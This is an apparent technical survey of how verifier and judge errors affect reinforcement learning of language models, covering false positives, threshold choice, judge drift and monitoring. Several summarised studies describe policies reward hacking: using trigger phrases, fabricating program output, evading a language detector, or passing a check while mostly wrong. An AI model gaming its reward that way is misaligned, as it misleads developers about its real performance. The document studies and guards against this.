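The damage from a given error rate can depend on how the errors are distributed within a group of responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. A response's reward was the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they selected each group of 16 responses with a certain probability and reversed all of its test results.

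Such a reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so the updates still point the right way on average when p is below 50%. With Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 without reversals, 0.884 with 20% and 0.870 with 30%, but it fell to 0.806 with 40%. The true losses could be larger, since the experiment used 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

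Errors on individual responses did more harm than errors on whole groups. At a rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing all the results for randomly chosen responses lowered it to 0.864. The difference in J/σ may explain this. With pass-or-fail rewards and a base rate of 90%, reversing whole groups leaves the standard deviation at 0.30, so the average gap is 0.8/0.30, or 2.7. Reversing individual verdicts raises the standard deviation to 0.38, which reduces the gap to 2.1. The comparison is only approximate, because the rewards were shares of tests passed and most settings had only one or two runs.

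Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table shows Qwen3 8B's best score in each setting:

| Passes turned into failures | F = 5% | F = 15% | F = 30% | F = 40% | F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
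| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from the scores in two corners of the grid (0.896 at bottom left, 0.878 at top right) that false negatives do less harm than false positives. In each group, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If both happened, the advantages reversed. If only one happened, every response had the same reward and the group provided no training signal about correctness. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged, so the grid cannot show a general preference for precision (few false positives) over recall (few false negatives).

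The grid gives a sense of how much results vary by chance. Settings with swapped error rates should perform alike, but their scores differ by up to 2.6 points, and every setting used the same single random seed. The score in the bottom right corner, where J is 0, is still well above the untrained model's 0.487. This is consistent with the theory, because responses without a properly marked block of code still received a penalty of 0.25, which the artificial errors never changed, so the policy could still learn to present its code correctly.

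The experiment by Rad and colleagues is better evidence on which error does more harm, because it flipped each verdict separately. Its result applies to a policy that starts with few correct responses. The formula for J/σ implies that the advantage of making only false negatives would reverse once more than half of the responses were correct.

### Two cuts instead of one

A single threshold forces a verdict on every response, including those the verifier can barely judge. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on a score for how trustworthy a verdict is. Above the upper threshold, training uses the verdict, pass or fail. Between the two, training uses the verdict only if a second verifier agrees with enough confidence. If the second verifier disagrees, the budget for second opinions has run out, or the score is below the lower threshold, training makes no update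 from that response.

The developer limits the share of updates that may point the wrong way, and the method chooses the thresholds that use the most verdicts within that limit. It checks that the limit is met on separate labelled data and must repeat the check whenever the policy or verifier changes. With Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K and a limit of 8%, training used 41% of the proposed updates, of which 7.0% pointed the wrong way. In a random selection of the same size, about 9.6% did. The second verifier raised the cost of verification by 16%.

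## False positives that the model learns to produce

The formulas in the previous section treat F as a fixed property of the verifier, but F is an average over the bad responses that the policy currently writes, and training changes those responses. If a verifier accepts bad responses because of some feature they contain, training makes that feature more common, so F rises even though the verifier stays the same.

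Suppose 20% of responses are correct and a verifier accepts all of them. It also accepts any response with a certain feature, which 2% of the incorrect responses have, and rejects the rest. The false positive rate F is then 2% and Youden's index is 0.98, so the verifier looks nearly perfect, but 7.4% of the responses it accepts are incorrect. A policy that learned to copy the accepted responses exactly would be right 92.6% of the time, and the verifier would accept all of its mistakes, so F would rise from 2% to 100%.

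The policy in this example still improved a great deal, so a high F late in training isn't always a serious problem. It matters more whether the share of accepted responses that are wrong stays near 7.4% or grows. If it grows enough, the reward keeps rising while real performance falls, which is known as reward hacking.

### Random errors and learnable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on a task where a program always knows the right answer: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, adding one type of error at a time to a perfect verifier. Random errors flipped a verdict by chance, whatever the response contained. Systematic errors depended on the content, such as a particular word or an answer close to the right one. The table gives accuracy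 on 500 new problems:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
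| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, but one systematic error left it far worse than before training. Egashira and colleagues stress that such a collapse can happen even when F is very low at the start.

With the 10% tolerance, F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the policy had little to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned a way of answering along with each word. With the polite word, it opened politely and then mostly calculated correctly, but with the programming language, it wrote something resembling code and made up the output.

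To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average GRPO advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Conditional advantage | Responses with the phrase before training | True reward after training |
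|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that tend to appear in correct answers led to a plateau. Of the two phrases that tend to appear in wrong answers, the more common one ruined the policy. The rarer one did almost no harm because the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

The same verifier can therefore ruin training for one policy and be harmless for another. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never named the programming language during training, so F stayed at 0 and the model learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

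Systematic false negatives did less damage, because training rewards a policy for avoiding them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to mislead the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. H also changes during training, but usually in the developer's favor. The exception is when a verifier rejects every correct answer to some type of prompt, because the policy then can't earn a reward on those prompts.

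### An error that pays only half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the systematic errors intermittent. When the verifier accepted only 80% of responses that named the programming language, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy didn't learn the exploit, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

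They give no reason for this, but the average rewards suggest an explanation, which is this reference's own. An exploit that always works earns 1, the same as a correct answer. Early in training, only about one in five honest attempts succeeds, so an honest attempt earns far less on average. Once nearly all responses use the exploit, they all pass, and training no longer makes updates that could bring correct answers back.

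An exploit that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, which is more than an honest attempt earns until the policy answers half the problems correctly. If the exploit is rare enough at first, accuracy can pass 50% before the exploit spreads, and training then removes it. An exploit that works 80% of the time has longer to spread, because accuracy must pass 80% before honest attempts earn more. Training can still remove it, because a correct answer always earns 1, which is above the average for a group in which some exploiting responses fail.

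As expected, occasional checks with a better verifier helped. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the trigger persisted because the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests for code

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring verifier errors. Each Python problem in MBPP comes with only a few tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. A companion set, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the verifier and five times with the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the study, including the main comparison and its margin.

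After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward in training. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.74 behind to 0.42 ahead). Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones before training, 14.5% in the first quarter of training, and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

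The wrong programs did not spread as the trigger words did, even though the policy had an opportunity to learn them. In 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the whole positive side of the update reinforced wrong programs.

One likely reason is that the planted errors rewarded a single habit that worked on every problem. A weak test suite, by contrast, accepts mistakes specific to one task, so learning one of them doesn't help with the next task. Zhang's evidence fits this explanation. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and on the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that an audit confirmed as wrong were all different. Training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching a general way to pass.

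Accuracy on held-out MBPP tasks also rose by less than 3 points in Zhang's main experiment, compared with 65 to 77 points in the arithmetic experiment. A policy that hardly changes has little chance to learn an exploit. Zhang also set the margin for an acceptable loss at 1.5 points, which is more than half of the total gain. The result is reassuring about short runs with small models, and Zhang limits the conclusion to those.

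The extra tests were also faulty. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention or ran out of time. Measuring F against a stricter verifier can therefore overstate it considerably.

A check that needed little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this share closely matched their ranking during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half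 of the false positives, but an average F for the whole dataset doesn't show which tasks produce the errors or which tests to repair first.

### When wrong responses crowd out correct ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the wrong share of accepted responses grows. Their model assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward. Call the wrong share q. For each kind of response, let s be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the change in the policy's parameters that makes that kind more common fastest. The wrong share grows when

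(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_wrong − s_correct|² > 0

where "wrong" means wrong but accepted. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor wrong accepted responses over correct ones. This can happen when the exploit and the right method have much in common and the exploit is easier. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so growth in the wrong share can feed on itself.

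In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct response, one wrong but accepted response and one rejected response, each with its own parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, by this reference's own calculation. The wrong share among accepted responses therefore grows if it is already above one half and shrinks if it is below.

In a real model, different responses share parameters, and the tipping point can be lower. Moya and colleagues simulated a policy with shared parameters from three starting values of q. Accuracy improved when q started at 0.1, improved and then declined at 0.3, and declined throughout at 0.5, although the reward rose in all three cases.

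This helps explain some of the earlier results. In Zhang's runs, q was about 15%, well below one half. In the arithmetic experiment, OLMo answered about 16% of problems correctly before training. The harmful phrase that appeared in 12.8% of its responses was almost as common as a correct answer, while the one that appeared in 5.9% was much less common than a correct answer. The comparison is rough because some responses with either phrase were correct.

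Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that made this gap easy to exploit. They first trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% wrong but acceptable to the verifier, and 40% unacceptable. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. This result shows how bad the outcome can be, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that outcome is because the setup made exploitation unusually easy.

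A developer who looked only at the verifier's results would have concluded that training had succeeded. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so no monitor that relies on it alone can detect the problem. Some independent labels are needed, though not necessarily many. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, the model reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

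### Weak and strong graders of a checklist

Exploitation also appears with ordinary language model judges, not just with artificial setups such as trigger words and two-digit checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with a checklist of criteria for each question. In each run, either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria a response met. Three more capable models served as a reference panel.

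Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected, weighted by the criteria's importance:

| Subject and judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
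| Science, weak | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column of figures is a share of all criteria, including those that responses met, so F itself is higher. The second column would probably rise somewhat even if the policy learned no exploits, because once the policy has met the criteria it can meet legitimately, more of the new credits have to be mistakes.

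An outside test suggests that the weak judge harmed the policy. On the medical conversations in HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The weak judge produced about seven times as many false positives as the stronger judge, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit for partly met criteria, treated implied content as if the response had stated it, or accepted content that was only on the right topic. Training increased the number of false positives without changing these proportions much.

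Better judging also left a problem that F cannot measure, because the checklist was incomplete. A judge that applied such a checklist perfectly would have an F of zero by the checklist's standard and would still reward worse answers. On medical questions, panel members preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

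### When a stricter standard helps

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether rewarding individual reasoning steps is worth the extra tokens, but it also compares a lenient verifier with a strict one. The researchers trained small models on competition math problems. Their usual verifier, the lenient one, checked a response's boxed answer, or the last number in the response if it had no box. The strict verifier credited only boxed answers.

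Some policies trained with the lenient rule as the reward gradually stopped boxing their answers. Singh and colleagues counted a policy as having drifted if its accuracy was more than 10 points higher by the lenient rule than by the strict one. In long runs with Qwen3-0.6B, they found drift in 33 of 396 evaluations with ordinary GRPO and in 4 of 396 with a method that selects prompts of medium difficulty. When they repeated both kinds of run with the strict rule as the reward, they found no drift in 792 evaluations of each.

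Even when graded by the lenient rule, ordinary GRPO ended 2.3 points more accurate with the strict reward than with the lenient one (95% interval 0.9 to 3.6). With prompt selection, the difference was 0.3 points and could easily be chance.

The strict verifier worked well because it blocked the one exploit the policies had been using, and because the policies could easily meet the new requirement by boxing their answers. Singh and colleagues made the verifier stricter by changing what it counted as evidence, whereas raising a score threshold requires more of the same evidence.

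The arithmetic experiment came closer to testing a stricter cut. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted any answer off by less than 100% with one that required an error below 10%. The stricter verifier raised accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%, and even there it stopped improving early. When a policy can already get close enough to the right answer to meet the tolerance, the reward gives it little incentive to get closer.

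In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by keeping only those above the correct value, or only those below it. F started lower, but the policies ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided range.

### When a stricter cut concentrates the exploits

Raising the threshold can make the problem worse if the responses that exploit the reward model score highest. For example, a batch of 1,000 responses might contain 500 acceptable ones, with an average score of 1.5, and 480 ordinary bad ones, with an average of 0. The other 20 are bad responses with a feature that the reward model overrates, as in the content-dependent errors described earlier, and they average 3. The scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1.

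| Cut | F | Acceptable share of what passes | Exploits as a share of what passes | Exploits as a share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 26% | 75% | 4% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 83% | 6% | 37% |
| 2.25 | 4% | 84% | 11% | 72% |
| 3 | 2% | 76% | 23% | 94% |

Raising the cut from 0.75 to 3 reduces F from 26% to 2% but increases the exploits' share of the accepted responses sixfold. Suppose the policy learns to reproduce the mix of responses that passed, each kind scores as before, and the developer filters again at the same cut. After three rounds at a cut of 0.75, 90% of the accepted responses are acceptable and 8% are exploits, compared with 6% and 94% at a cut of 3.

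Each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to acceptable responses by the exploits' pass rate divided by H, the pass rate of acceptable responses. At a cut of 0.75, this factor is 99% divided by 77%, or about 1.3. At a cut of 3, it is 50% divided by 7%, or about 7.5. If exploits scored like acceptable responses, the factor would be 1 at every cut, and if they scored lower, a stricter cut would help remove them.

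GRPO has the same problem. In a large group drawn from the first batch, an exploit's average advantage is slightly less than twice that of an acceptable response at a cut of 0.75, and about 20 times as large at a cut of 3.

The developer would get little warning from the first batch. At either threshold, about three quarters of the accepted responses are acceptable, and F is far lower at the higher threshold. Reading the highest-scoring mistakes would be more informative, because nearly all the mistakes that score above 3 share the same feature.

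## Judges whose cut moves during training

The share of responses a judge accepts can rise during training for three reasons. The policy may be getting better, or it may be learning to produce whatever the judge overrates, which raises the judge's false-positive rate. The judge's cut may also have moved, for example because a provider updated the model behind it. All three can raise the share by the same amount, but they call for different corrections.

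### Three reasons for the same acceptance rate

Suppose the invented reward model has its cut at 0.75 and half of all responses are acceptable, so it accepts 50% of them. Later it accepts 60%. The table gives three possible reasons, and the figures are the reference's own:

| What changed | Accepted | H | F | d′ | Acceptable share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 77% |
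| The cut fell to about 0.42 | 60% | 86% | 34% | 1.5 | 72% |
| Bad responses score 0.57 higher | 60% | 77% | 43% | 0.93 | 64% |
| The base rate rose to 68% | 60% | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 88% |

To tell these cases apart, the developer draws responses at random from the current policy, has people label them, and computes the base rate, H and F. The sample has to include rejected responses. If people label only the responses that passed, the developer learns only the figure in the last column, which falls both when the cut drops and when bad responses score higher.

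Even with a full sample, the developer cannot tell from H and F alone whether the cut has fallen by 0.33 or the policy has adopted a style that adds 0.33 to every score, because both change H and F in exactly the same way. To find out, the developer can have the current judge rescore a fixed set of old labelled responses, called anchors. Changes in the policy cannot affect these scores, so if they move, the judge has changed.

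Small samples will miss changes of this size. Measuring an F of 23% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 270 labelled bad responses.

### Cuts that wander in people

The people who label training data also have cuts, and psychologists have long known that these move. A person who has just answered "yes" is often more likely to answer "yes" again. To explain such patterns, Treisman and Williams proposed that people adjust their cut after each response.

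In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated observers whose previous answers had no influence on the next one, but whose criterion drifted slowly at random. The observers still appeared to repeat themselves, because a low criterion stays low for a while and produces a run of "yes" answers. A run of "harmful" labels from one annotator is therefore weak evidence that the annotator is reacting to earlier labels.

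The drift also made the observers look less sensitive than they were. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, which is the reference's own. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of s. A response passes when its score minus the cut is above zero, and that difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The measured sensitivity is therefore

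measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

With s at 0.5, a true d′ of 1.5 looks like 1.34. If the average cut is at the midpoint, errors rise from 22.7% to 25.1%. With s at 1, d′ looks like 1.06 and errors reach 30%. A developer who saw only the lower d′ might hire more skilled annotators, even though clearer instructions or regular calibration would help more.

Vloeberghs and colleagues' method estimates how a person's criterion moves from as few as 500 decisions, a number many labelling projects can reach. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, because an annotator who picks the better of two responses doesn't need a cut. A moving cut can distort absolute labels, such as the harmful-or-harmless labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF.

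### Rewards and rare targets

Rewards can move the cut away from its best position. People tend to shift their criterion too little. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that they fall further short when the two correct answers earn unequal rewards than when the base rate changes. Animals sometimes shift too far when rewards are unequal.

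Koß and colleagues build on the matching law, an old finding that animals divide their responses between two options in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. For stimuli that are hard to tell apart, a version of the law applies to each stimulus separately:

odds of answering "yes" = (rewards for "yes" / rewards for "no")^a × b × d, when "yes" is correct

odds of answering "yes" = (rewards for "yes" / rewards for "no")^a × b / d, when "no" is correct

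Here a measures how strongly rewards affect behavior, b is a fixed preference for one answer, and d measures how easy the stimuli are to tell apart. If an observer has a hit rate (H) of 77% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 23% under equal rewards, then b is 1 and d is 3.4. If "yes" then earns four times as many rewards as "no" and a is 0.5, H rises to 87% and F to 37%.

In one experiment that Koß and colleagues describe, researchers changed how often animals saw each stimulus but held the ratio of rewards fixed. The animals' choices for each stimulus stayed the same, so their criterion followed the rewards rather than the base rate. If annotators behave similarly, a bonus for every harmful response they find will make them flag more harmless ones, whatever the true share of harmful responses is.

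When people watch for something that seldom happens, they detect less of it as time passes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers have usually attributed this to failing attention, although a stricter criterion would also lower the detection rate. False alarms can distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion becomes stricter. But if false alarms are already close to zero, they have little room to drop.

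A change in a reviewer's standard can be hard to detect when a well-trained policy produces few harmful responses. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the reviewer starts to require stronger evidence before flagging and the catch rate falls to 60%, the wrong-flag rate falls to about 0.2%. Among 200 harmless responses, the expected number of wrong flags falls from two to about 0.4, a change too small to notice. A developer could add known harmful responses to measure the catch rate better, but this raises the share of harmful responses and may loosen the reviewer's standard.

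### How prompts and stated base rates move a model's cut

Language models used as judges don't get tired, but small changes to a prompt can move their cut a long way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and read its preference from the probabilities of the two answers. Some prompts also stated what share of the texts came from an AI. The table gives the average size of each change, in standard deviations:

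| Change to the prompt | Shift in the cut | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated AI share of 80% instead of 20% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| The two answer options in reverse order | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| A sentence about the base rate added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

d′ did not change in a consistent direction. The averages for the cut include many cases where a model gave nearly every text the same answer, so its measured cut could hardly move. In the most striking case, the version of OLMo 2 without post-training answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the options in one order and for none of them when the order was reversed.

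The models also differed widely in how much weight they gave the stated base rate. Raising the AI share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer's log odds should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before post-training, the models' log odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After it, they rose by 3.67 to 10.93 in five models, but by only 1.21 in the sixth, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason.

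These differences can change the verdict. Suppose a judge learns that 80% of responses are acceptable and then scores one that gives no evidence either way. The right probability is 80%. A judge that gives the base rate half its proper weight would give 67%, and one that gives it double weight would give 94%. If the developer accepts responses scored above 90%, this one would be accepted only under the judge that doubles the weight.

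The exact weight depends on the wording. When the base-rate sentence mentioned the human share first, the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log odds in general, so part of the apparent overweighting is general overconfidence. Most of the models could barely tell the two kinds of text apart, and a judge that is good at its task might behave differently. Still, a developer who writes "most of these responses are correct" into a judge's prompt cannot assume the judge will adjust correctly. The statement also goes out of date as the policy improves.

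Prompts can shift the balance between a judge's false positives and false negatives even when its accuracy is high. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to very hard questions and had them mark 600 responses. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. More detailed prompts rarely changed accuracy, but they lowered the share of errors that were false positives by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed this share by up to 56.1 points, while reducing reasoning had no effect. An average judge made only about 21 errors, so the figures for single judges are imprecise. The share also depends on how many of the responses were wrong, so it doesn't directly measure the cut.

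System prompts have a similar effect on refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, the type of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in 13 models' cuts, after allowing for other factors, but only 8% of the variation in their sensitivity. The prompt's clarity accounted for 19% of the variation in cuts and 1% of the variation in sensitivity.

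Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the judge's majority verdict changed for several questions. The sample is tiny, and the judges were choosing between two responses, so the result shows that verdicts are unstable but not that a cut moved. In an audit, H and F apply only to the model and prompt they were measured with, so a developer who edits the prompt has to measure them again.

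### Temperature and the point at which models act

Temperature changed both the cut and the evidence in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. The study had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, and used the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. As temperature rose, the cut became stricter, as the researcher had predicted, but the area under the ROC curve also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. The area rose because the probabilities of right and wrong answers spread further apart, not because the models knew more. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

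Temperature cannot change a finished response, but it can change a judge's verdict on it. If the judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, raising the temperature has the same effect as moving the cut at random between verdicts. This argument is the reference's own. At a temperature near zero, the judge always gives the more probable verdict, which amounts to a fixed cut at 50%. At a temperature of 1, it accepts a response that it rates at 70% only seven times in ten. For a calibrated judge as sensitive as the invented reward model, H would fall from 77% to about 69% and F would rise from 23% to about 31%, so d′ would appear to be 1.0 instead of 1.5. Reading the probability directly and applying a fixed cut avoids this loss.

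To compare cuts across models, researchers need a common scale of evidence. Dong and colleagues built one with FlipAct, a set of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation. A rule scores each question by how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. Using a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and "yes" is correct for any score above zero. A model's cut is the score at which its fitted rate of "yes" answers crosses one half.

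Of the 21 models whose cuts could be measured well without extended reasoning, 18 answered "yes" too rarely. Two releases of the same model, Mistral-Small-24B, had cuts of +2.18 and −1.10, so one acted too rarely and the other too often. A developer who upgraded from one release to the other without changing the prompt could reverse the direction of a judge's errors.

A model's cut can partly reflect a bias toward one of the answer words. Dong and colleagues checked for this by also asking models whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. For four models, a bias toward the word "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The same check is easy to run on a judge by asking in some cases whether a response is right and in others whether it is wrong.

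A judge's cut on one task is a poor predictor of its cut on another. The models' cuts on FlipAct were almost uncorrelated with their cuts on three of four other benchmarks, so a developer has to audit a judge on the responses it will grade.

### Verifiers facing stronger models

Even when neither the judge nor its instructions change, the judge can become less accurate as the responses it reads improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones, for a false-positive rate F of 32%. When it checked solutions by the stronger Qwen3-32B, it rejected only 17% of the wrong ones, and F rose to 83%.

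Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. A separate model that looked for obvious errors did find fewer in the stronger models' solutions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) similarly found that three verifiers caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than those by two stronger models.

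It is harder to tell whether the verifiers lost sensitivity or became more lenient, because H also rose with the strength of the model, to nearly 100%. If Qwen2.5-72B's H had been 90% for the weaker model, its sensitivity would be unchanged with an H of 99.7% for the stronger one, but clearly lower with an H of 98%. Distinguishing rates this close to 100% takes many hundreds of labels, as it does for reviewers whose false alarm rates are close to zero.

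The verifier helps a strong policy much less than a weak one. Suppose a weak policy is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct responses (H) and 32% of its incorrect ones (F). Then 55% of accepted responses are correct. If a strong policy is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 98% of its correct responses and 83% of its incorrect ones, then 83% of accepted responses are correct, barely more than the 80% without a verifier.

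Separately, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they tried to solve the problems themselves, got them wrong and rejected solutions that disagreed with their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A developer who moves to harder prompts during training can therefore lower H without changing the judge.

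Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so their result doesn't show how far F rises as a single policy improves. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning, and that for checkers with a reference answer the decline is only a hypothesis. In a related case they report, a model trained on its own majority answers, and the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

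Checking a response several times with the same verifier may not catch more mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of accepting a wrong response as varying from one response to another. Suppose F, the share of wrong responses accepted, is 20%. If every wrong response has a 20% chance of passing each check, independently, requiring two passes reduces F to 4%. But if the verifier always accepts one wrong response in five and always rejects the others, F stays at 20% however many times it checks. This is another reason to measure F on the policy's own mistakes rather than on artificial ones, as the paper recommends.

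### Detecting a change in the judge

Many developers use judges that another company hosts and can update without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a way to detect such updates with anchors, a fixed set of responses that people label before monitoring starts. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one anchor, and the monitor checks whether the gap between that score and the human label differs from the gap at the start.

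The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Each new gap multiplies the stake by a number above 1 if the judge has moved in the direction of the bet, and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the judge has not changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Five scored qualities with a bet in each direction make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any stake reaches 200 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

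This guarantee matters because an ordinary significance test eventually produces false alarms when it is repeated. When Li repeated such a test after every new anchor, it raised an alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed.

A second monitor watches the scores of new responses. If it sounds an alarm and the anchors do too, either earlier or within a set window afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the second monitor sounds an alarm, it attributes the change to the system that produces the responses. Li tested the method on two real changes:

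- **A new model version.** The judge switched from one Gemini model to another, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method identified this as a change in the judge in all 60 runs.
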